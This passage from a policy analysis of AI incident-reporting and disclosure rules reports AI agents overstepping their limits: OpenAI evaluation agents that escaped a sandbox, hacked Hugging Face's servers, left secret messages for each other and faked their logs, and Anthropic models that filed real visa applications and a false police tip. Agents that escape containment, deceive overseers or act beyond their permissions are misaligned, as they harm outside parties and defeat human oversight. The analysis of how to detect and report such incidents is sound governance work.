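| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; test scores; its share of the compute used to run models internally | Shows how fast internal AI is advancing | Reveals strategy and may provoke a race |
| Usage | Tasks; how long the model works without human direction; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Indicates how serious an internal accident could be | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
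| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misalignment | Gives outsiders evidence that safeguards work | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behavior | Shows whether anyone is responsible for stopping a dangerous use | Reveals weak procedures and may discourage self-examination |

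Specific answers are much more useful than general assurances. As an example of governance, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for alignment problems before using it widely inside the company. Readers can ask whether 24 hours was enough, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had said only that it had "appropriate procedures".

They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with longer reports when the risk has changed more. A developer whose models had changed little since the last quarter could mostly confirm its previous report, but would still list any new privileged task. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to find and list all its internal models, but they did not estimate it.

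Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities for developers that cannot answer every question at once: which worrying behaviors the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The question about reviewed changes is the strongest, because the answer is a number that an examiner can check against the developer's records. The question about abilities requires only a broad comparison, so a developer could answer it with a vague sentence unless the agency specified tests.

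Charnock and colleagues chose these four partly because they impose little burden or risk on companies. As a result, the list omits the share of compute that goes to internal models, which could give an early sign that AI was taking over AI research. They object mainly that disclosing this share might reveal a company's strategy to rivals and lead them to speed up. Both risks come mainly from publication, so a law that lets companies report confidentially to the regulator could reasonably add the share to the list.

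## Defining a reportable incident

An incident report is due only if an event meets the definition in the statute, whereas a quarterly report is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. A definition that is too narrow will leave the government unaware of important events, while one that is too broad may make it hard for officials to find the serious cases among the trivial ones.

### What a drafter has to choose

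Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running code or visiting websites. The developer has cut the agent off from the internet, but it gets online anyway and tries to log in to a stranger's server. The attempt fails and does no damage.

A definition based on actual harm would not cover the failed login. Such definitions are easy to apply, because a company can usually tell whether someone has died or a machine has stopped working. But Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that isn't already public. A definition based on risk could cover the failed login, but somebody would have to judge how dangerous it was, and people inside the company may disagree.

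The drafter can also choose between a list of events and a general test. An engineer who discovers a problem can apply a list quickly, but legislators have to foresee everything that belongs on it. A general test, such as "any significant failure of a safeguard", covers unforeseen events but leaves the company to decide what is significant. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to revise the definition. They expect some kinds of event to matter less once people understand them, so the agency should be able to remove items as well as add them.

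The developer in the example may never release its agent, so a definition limited to released models would not cover the event even if the login had succeeded.

Near misses are the hardest to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The paper counts an event as an incident if it caused real-world harm or could have. Almost any malfunction might have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, so a statute has to specify how close the harm must have been.

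### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The definition lists four categories, three of which require actual harm.

| Category | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
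| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

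Under the category for compromised weights, a developer must report a theft only if it leads to an injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the most capable model in California without creating a duty to report, and the developer would have little chance of tracing a later injury to a copy it could not observe. Arnold and Llerena would require a report of any model theft or loss of control, even without harm.

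The loss-of-control category depends on bodily injury, however minor. It would cover an out-of-control model that injured someone's foot with a warehouse robot, but not one that erased a hospital's billing records. California's statute also does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a developer has lost control of an agent that disobeys for ten minutes before someone shuts it down.

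The government would usually know about a catastrophe before receiving a report of it, but the report could still be useful if officials did not know that an AI model was involved.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it covers models at every stage, including training and internal use. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible because developers run tests that try to make their models deceive them, and requiring them to report every deception they elicited would discourage this testing.

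Official and press accounts have tended to overlook this category. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* likewise says companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

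### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

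The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the definition broad. If a doctor gives a fatal dose because a model miscalculated it, the model has indirectly led to the death. One death is enough, and harm to property only has to be serious, whereas California's catastrophe category requires over $1 billion in damage. The item on fundamental rights can cover discrimination and privacy violations, which the American definitions leave out.

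The definition is strict in other respects. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair within hours might not count. The event must also lead to harm, which excludes near misses.

The Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Its reporting rules also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Signatories report when they have good reason to suspect that their model was involved, even without proof.

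The Act is weakest on unreleased models because a developer could argue that it does not yet apply to them. A developer could make the same argument about the notice of training runs.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents were supposed to work on set tasks in an isolated environment, but they left it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently because they expected to find something there that would help them pass the test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company.

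The California State Assembly paper quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation in late August, which found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

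The attack injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. That rules out every state category except deception. They divide that category into three elements and find some doubt about whether the attack meets each one.

| Element | Reasons to think the breach meets it | Reasons to think it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, without trying to mislead anyone |
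| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test measured hacking on set tasks, and nobody planned for an attack on a real company | The agents were in the middle of an evaluation, with safeguards switched off |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real cyberattack without human direction | The harm was small, and most improvements in capability raise the risk somewhat |

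KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading is closer to the statute. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously designed to do that.

Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic risk element the hardest to satisfy because the breach was so far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, though on a far smaller scale than the definition requires.

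Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. In the quoted remark, Snow did not identify the missing element. A spokesperson for the office added that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true, but it hardly answers the criticism, since few such incidents involve a company's own models attacking someone else.

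State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, because that bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether it did, much as it could under SB 53.

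OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. That does not prove the Act required it to. The breach killed nobody, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach might have infringed data protection rights if the agents had taken personal information, but when KQED reported on it in July, it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, has a rule on cyberattacks that fits the breach much better. One of the two models was already public, which weakens any argument that the Act did not yet apply.

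### Investigating before reporting

To decide whether the deception category applies, a developer has to know what its agents were trying to do, whether they hid it, and what the episode implies about the risk of a catastrophe. It can usually learn this only by investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so developers shouldn't need it to decide whether to report.

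The Hugging Face breach shows that an investigation can change whether an incident appears reportable. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents used deception. But California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI had discovered the breach by 21 July, so that period would have ended about three weeks before the investigators published their findings.

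More investigation would not fully settle whether the breach "materially increased" the risk, because the statute states no baseline. Suppose a company put the yearly chance of its agents causing a catastrophic cyberattack at 1 in 10,000 before the breach and 1 in 2,000 afterwards. The second estimate is five times as high as the first, but only 0.04 percentage points higher. The statute does not specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters. One could also argue that the breach did not increase the risk at all, since the agents had been just as dangerous the day before and the attack only revealed it.

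Requiring companies to report deception only once they have established it also discourages them from investigating, just as requiring them to report test results but not to run tests discourages testing. A company that ends its investigation early can truthfully say that it never established deception.

A drafter can avoid much of the difficulty by defining a reportable incident in terms of facts that a developer is likely to know on the first day, such as that an agent reached a network it had no permission to use, or that the activity log does not match the server records. The report can then list the agent's intentions and the implications for catastrophic risk as questions for the company to answer when it can. A reasonable-suspicion trigger, like the one in the Code, would help with facts that remain uncertain.

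### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a definition that fits the breach better. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives voluntary advice to organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

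Under their definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. OpenAI's agents therefore caused a control incident when they left the test environment, before they reached Hugging Face.

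The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, an agent might try to switch off its monitoring software and fail because it lacks permission. Near misses are usually defined by harm, which places them at a later stage. If an agent escapes its test environment and does no damage, the agencies would call that a control incident, but under a harm-based definition it would be a near miss. A statute that borrows from both traditions has to choose one meaning of "near miss" and use it consistently.

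According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into somebody else's servers, as happened at Hugging Face. But control incidents need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorization. Hoefer thinks the definition also fits an Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications when it was supposed to fill in a practice one.

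The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused by manipulating the agent. The agencies treat these actions as instructed because a person directed them. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In a backdoored model, the attacker has tampered with the training so that the model misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. For example, if an agent forwards a company's payroll file to a stranger, the company has a cybersecurity incident if the agent was following a command hidden in an email, but a control incident if the agent decided by itself that forwarding the file would help it finish its task.

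The distinction is useful for learning from incidents. A company responds to an attack by blocking the attacker and filtering what the agent reads, but neither step helps with an agent that misbehaves unprompted. The agencies are also addressing attacks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general incident-response guidance and is considering separate parts for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

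Victims may care less about the distinction. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services, calls the exclusion of manipulated agents a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in a wide definition, but a business needs to know that its files were stolen even if the agent that took them was manipulated.

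Limiting a mandatory law to uninstructed actions would also create a practical problem. A developer that discovers its agent inside somebody else's network may not know for days whether an attacker put it there, so it would again have to finish an investigation before it knew whether to report. A statute can keep the agencies' distinction by requiring the report to state the cause and accepting "not yet known" as a first answer.

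Other parts of the definition also suit voluntary guidance better than a law with penalties. A company that wants to learn from its mistakes can decide which actions were "significant" and which unwritten policies its agents broke. In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Such a penalty would be hard to justify for misjudging an "implicit" policy. The federal terms may still acquire some legal force, since they are expected to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, according to the National Law Review's analysis of the agencies' document.

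### How much to include

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents had breached, and AI developers' own announcements. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting laws at the time, GovAI infers that those laws have important gaps.

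The recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use has the stronger evidence. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to the California State Assembly. OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

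OpenAI's wording covers conduct that "could" do this, so the duty could apply before any harm occurred. But it would not cover an agent that disabled its developer's monitoring without trying to access anyone else's computers. OpenAI addresses internal security separately, by asking for stronger protections throughout development. The request also concerns monitoring, and the state would learn what the monitors found only if the legislature added a duty to report it.

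Hoefer explains that a collection of near-miss reports can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. This argument for reporting near misses is stronger for catastrophic risks, because a government would act too late if it waited for enough disasters to find a pattern.

Companies could share near misses voluntarily instead. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, separates formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests. An informal briefing can include guesses that a company's lawyers would remove from a statutory filing. But voluntary sharing only covers companies that are willing to share. When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers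 that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain their models. KQED noted that similar events may have happened at other companies.

Over-reporting is a danger, but its size depends on which events count. Mitiga's co-founder writes that four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and he estimates the true number at more than 80. A small office could read that many reports, about 8 to 20 a month across the four companies. He compiled the estimate himself, and it includes only cases that somebody noticed and documented, but even several times as many would be manageable.

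Near misses could be far more common. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitors flag one in a thousand. If one flag in a hundred is a genuine attempt to get past a control, the developer has 10 near misses a day, or about 900 a quarter. An official who received that many separate notices from each developer would soon stop reading them closely.

A disclosure law should also require a single report for actions with a common cause. The breach of Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and 17,600 actions, and a careless definition could treat each agent or action as a separate incident.

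If the law defines a reportable incident vaguely, a cautious company will report everything, while a less cautious one will use the doubt to report little. A government comparing the two might conclude that the cautious company is more dangerous. Close monitoring can also make a developer look more dangerous, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more to report. Officials should therefore be slow to treat a high number of reports as a sign of poor safety.

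Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reports on whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. These criteria describe well what a regulator wants to know, but using "unexpected" as a legal test would give a company that expects its agents to cheat less to report than one that is surprised by it. An agency could use the principle to write a list of reportable events for companies to apply.

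Arnold and Llerena also point out that how broadly the law should define a reportable incident depends on how much work a report requires. Existing state reports require little more than a date and a brief summary, so the law could ask for them in many more cases. The narrow categories make more sense for disclosures that take more work.

### A two-level definition

A statute can define reportable incidents at two levels, requiring developers to send a brief notice for many kinds of event and a full report for a few. Ziosi and colleagues include the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Under a two-level definition, developers do some of that triage before they send anything to the state.

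The following version uses facts a developer can usually establish early. The figures are illustrative, and an agency should be able to change them.

| Type of event | Brief notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A model enters a computer system, account or network without permission from its owner or from the developer | The system belongs to someone outside the company |
| Oversight | A model disables, evades or falsifies the developer's monitoring or records | The developer takes more than 24 hours to notice |
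| Weights | A person or a model gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights | A copy leaves the developer's control |
| Outside contact | A model sends a message, makes a payment or submits a form to an outsider without authorization | The agency asks for one |
| Harm | A model's malfunction or unauthorized action contributes to bodily injury or to more than $1 million in damage | Someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the damage exceeds $10 million |

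For every event in the table, the duty would cover models in training, evaluation and internal use as well as released ones. It would begin when the developer had reasonable grounds to suspect an event, and would apply whether or not an attacker had manipulated the model. Behavior deliberately provoked in a test would not count as long as it stayed inside the test. The agency could ask for a full report on any notice, because an event may turn out to be more serious than it first looked. The four existing state categories could remain as additional grounds for a full report.

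The rule for near misses should limit the number of individual notices. A developer could send a notice only when one remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented an event in the table, and include all other blocked attempts in its quarterly report as totals for each type. Most of the 900 near misses in the earlier example would then become a few lines of figures. A company might exaggerate how many safeguards remained, so it should have to name them in its records.

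The access rule refers to the owner's permission because of Anthropic's three cases. According to Mitiga's co-founder, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. It is doubtful that the attacks were "uninstructed", since the models may have been doing what their instructions described. But the outside organizations had not given permission, so Anthropic would have had to file a full report on each case.

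OpenAI would have had to submit a brief notice about the breach of Hugging Face once it had reasonable grounds to suspect that its agents had left the test environment. It might also have had to submit one before the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, but it is unclear whether that activity included unauthorized access or interference with monitoring.

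OpenAI would have owed a full report because its agents had entered another company's servers. It would not have had to decide whether the agents had been deceptive, whether the test was designed to elicit what they did, or how much the risk of a catastrophe had grown. The deadline for the full report would have run from 21 July at the latest, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It could have run from 16 July if Hugging Face's description of the attack matched activity already visible in OpenAI's records.

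## Setting deadlines and the contents of an incident report

The deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from when the developer discovers it, not when it happens, so a law with a 15-day deadline can still leave the government uninformed for months. Drafters therefore have to choose the event that starts the reporting period as carefully as the number of days. The contents of the report matter too, since a prompt report may be of little use to officials if it is only four lines long.

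### From the event to the report

The time before a government hears of an incident has three parts:

total delay = detection delay + assessment delay + filing delay

Detection delay runs from the event until someone at the company notices it. Assessment delay runs from that point until the company concludes that the law requires a report. Filing delay is the time the company then takes to send the report.

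Suppose an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server on 1 March. An engineer notices on 1 May, the company's lawyers decide on 20 May that the break-in is reportable, and the company files a report on 22 May. The detection delay is 61 days, the assessment delay is 19 days and the filing delay is 2 days. If the law allows three days from the lawyers' decision, the company has complied, even though the government heard about the break-in 82 days after it happened.

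These are the main deadlines for reporting AI incidents, along with two from cybersecurity that drafters often borrow. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
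| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Representative Moran's federal bill | AI incidents | 7 days |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents at operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
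| SEC cyber rule | Material cybersecurity incidents at listed companies | 4 business days |

CSIS describes both the Californian and the European deadlines as tiered by severity, but the tiers use different criteria. California shortens the deadline when someone is about to get hurt. The Code mostly sets deadlines by the kind of harm that has already occurred, and gives a company longer to report a death than a disrupted power grid. This difference makes sense if the purpose of a fast report is to let somebody respond, because engineers can still restore the power.

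### What starts the clock

Under SB 53, a developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". This could mean 15 days from when the developer learns of the event, or from when it learns that the event meets the statutory definition. If an agent may have deceived its developer, the developer could need weeks of investigation to determine whether the event meets that definition.

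The statute also leaves open whose discovery starts the deadline. An automated monitor might flag a log on Monday, an engineer might read it on Thursday, and the legal department might hear of it two weeks later. A January 2026 guide for company lawyers, published on Mondaq, lists "discover" among the undefined terms that a company should define for itself. The advice is sensible, but it lets each developer decide when its own deadline begins, at least until a court or the state attorney general disagrees.

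California's 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, but three of the four categories of these incidents require harm to have already happened. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to injure someone for the first time, and the model has not deceived the developer, the 24-hour duty may not apply until after the injury.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, but how strict it is also depends on when the period starts. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, it started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Governor Hochul's announcement that December described the period as starting when the company determines that an incident occurred, which would exclude the time the company takes to make that determination.

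The EU Code's reporting periods start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If a hospital patient dies because of a model's advice, the developer's 10 days begin when it learns of the connection, which may be long after the death. CIRCIA's 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. Companies do not have to comply until a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

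The reporting period starts latest under the SEC's 2023 rule. A listed company must file within four business days of determining that a cyber incident is material to investors, and it must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The time from discovery to filing can therefore vary widely. Microsoft filed a week after discovering, on 12 January 2024, that Russian state hackers had been in its systems since late November. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed 43 days after learning, on 12 December 2023, of a similar intrusion dating back to May.

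Neither company had concluded that its incident was material, but both filed under the form's item for material incidents and wrote that the intrusion had not materially affected their operations. Other companies did the same, and in May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate disclosure division asked companies to use a different item for incidents they had not found to be material. Some companies had filed early, with little to say about the consequences, whereas the rule's critics might have expected them to put off the finding to avoid filing. A single report cannot easily be both early and complete, and letting the company's own finding trigger the report does not solve this.

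The difference between triggers could also affect whether a federal report can replace a state one. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A deadline of four business days from a finding can allow a later report than one of 15 days from discovery. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's 43 days would have broken the 15-day limit if the clock had started when the company first learned of the intrusion.

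The White House has asked companies to report incidents quickly but has not defined how quickly. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote a statement of 9 October from the administration's Super Intelligence Force that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". In it, the task force called this "not optional" but did not specify a penalty, define an incident or say when the reporting period starts. Hoefer writes that a few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

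### Three incidents from 2026

The task force issued that statement after Anthropic told the government that its models had misused public websites during tests. According to Curi and colleagues, one model submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

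On 18 July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (Anderson) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, the model claimed that someone matching a supposed description had been near the crime scene (PJ Media, *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers*, 2026). A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it.

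In the third case, OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Probably none of the three was a critical safety incident under state law. The table is based on the assumptions that each was reportable, that every deadline ran from discovery, and that telling the affected government counted as reporting. The Philadelphia dates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

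| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July | May and August |
| Discovery by the developer | August | 28 September | Late September |
| Notice to the government | 10 September | 7 October | 8 October |
| Detection delay | 44 to 74 days | 72 days | About four to five months for the first, three to nine weeks for the rest |
| Discovery to notice | 10 to 40 days | 9 days | At least 8 days |
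| 15-day deadline | Met only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August | Met | Met only if Anthropic learned on or after 23 September |
| 7-day deadline | Missed | Missed by 2 days | Missed |
| 72-hour deadline | Missed | Missed by 6 days | Missed |

If the Medicare access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have missed the Code's five-day deadline too. The SEC's deadline would probably not have applied in any of the cases, because none was likely to matter much to investors.

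PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, which would make the detection delay more than a year. Other accounts, including Hoefer's, treat the events of May and August as a single sequence, and the table does the same.

The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", and almost all of it came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the notice from 7 October to 1 October and cut the wait from 81 days to 75. In the Medicare case, the same deadline would have cut the wait by between 7 and 37 days. But even if OpenAI had called the Australian government within an hour of finding out, the government would still have heard at least six weeks after the event.

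### Reducing the delay before detection

Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing old transcripts of what its models had done. In a passage quoted by PJ Media, the company says the review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, then expanded to tests in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic found the visa applications and the false tip only after this expansion, when the records were weeks or months old.

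Such a review can easily miss an incident. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, but left out a separate batch. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across that batch, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic might have discovered the fourth much later if outsiders had not been investigating the first three.

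A deadline that starts at discovery does not reward this kind of searching, because a developer that never reads its transcripts never discovers anything in them and so never files late. Federal health-privacy rules address this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that anyone on the organization's staff knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. They also specify whose knowledge counts, which SB 53 does not. But nobody has established what reasonable diligence means for an AI company with millions of agent logs, so a developer could argue about it for years.

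A fixed review period is easier to enforce. A law could, for example, require developers to check the logs of every test with possible internet access within 30 days, and to report within 72 hours of finding grounds for suspicion. The longest lawful delay for any event the check caught would then be about 33 days. If Anthropic had found the May visa application on that schedule, it would have known by the end of June that its test could reach the live website, more than a month before the other 19 applications.

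The rule would cost developers money, though software can do the first pass of the review. It would also be a narrow substantive rule, like a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities. The missing batch suggests also requiring a complete list of test runs, so that a developer or auditor can check that the review covered everything.

### What California's report would leave out

A Californian incident report has to contain four items. If the visa case had been reportable, Anthropic could have filled them in like this:

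| Required item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | May and August 2026 |
| Why it qualifies | A model acted outside the limits of its test without human direction |
| Short and plain statement | During a test with a practice government form, a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them. |
| Whether it was associated with internal use | Yes, internal testing |

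The second entry is invented, because the case does not clearly fit any of the four statutory categories.

The report would be complete under the statute, but an official could do very little with it. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report on the Hugging Face breach would have answered, and most of them also apply to the visa case. The first group, which they credit to Stephen Casper, concerns how worrying the behavior was. An official would want to know how hard it was for the model to reach the live site, whether its instructions pushed it to finish at any cost, and how its safeguards differed from those of the version that customers use. The case would show careless testing if the test environment had an open internet connection and the prompt said "submit the form", but it would be evidence about the model itself if the model had to get around a block.

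Another group of questions concerns the company's own practices: how it detected the incident, how long that took, how quickly it told the people affected, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. The last question is especially relevant here because the first application came about three months before the others. The remaining questions concern the future, including whether any harm is continuing, when the company will resume testing, and what it still does not understand.

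Anthropic has answered some of these voluntarily. In its published report, it told Anderson's readers that most of the behaviors were a form of "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and that it was changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice form, and the number of applications came from the State Department, so readers had to combine two accounts to understand the incident.

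California's four items also omit the date of discovery. Without it, the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell from a report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline. A report does not have to name the model either, so officials might not be able to connect two incidents with the same cause. The office may be able to ask for both details without new legislation, because the statute requires a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items and does not forbid others. It is less clear whether the office could penalize a developer for leaving an extra field blank.

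Voluntary disclosures also often lack detail. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version.

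Manifold, the vendor that compiled this tally, has an interest in making the problem look large. It also decided which events to include and what counted as a full explanation. But the median may well be too low, because the list ended on 30 October. It could include a September incident only if somebody had disclosed it within about two months, so it missed the slowest disclosures. The median also combines detection time with all later delays, so it does not show whether companies took longer to detect incidents or to disclose them.

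The missing model names are the easiest of these failures to correct. A developer can see in its log which model it was running, and naming it lets other users of that model look for the same behavior. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that AI companies could learn from the public catalog of software flaws, which gives each flaw a number and a standard description. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. A software flaw is usually reproducible, but an agent may misbehave once in a thousand attempts at the same task.

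### OpenAI's voluntary framework

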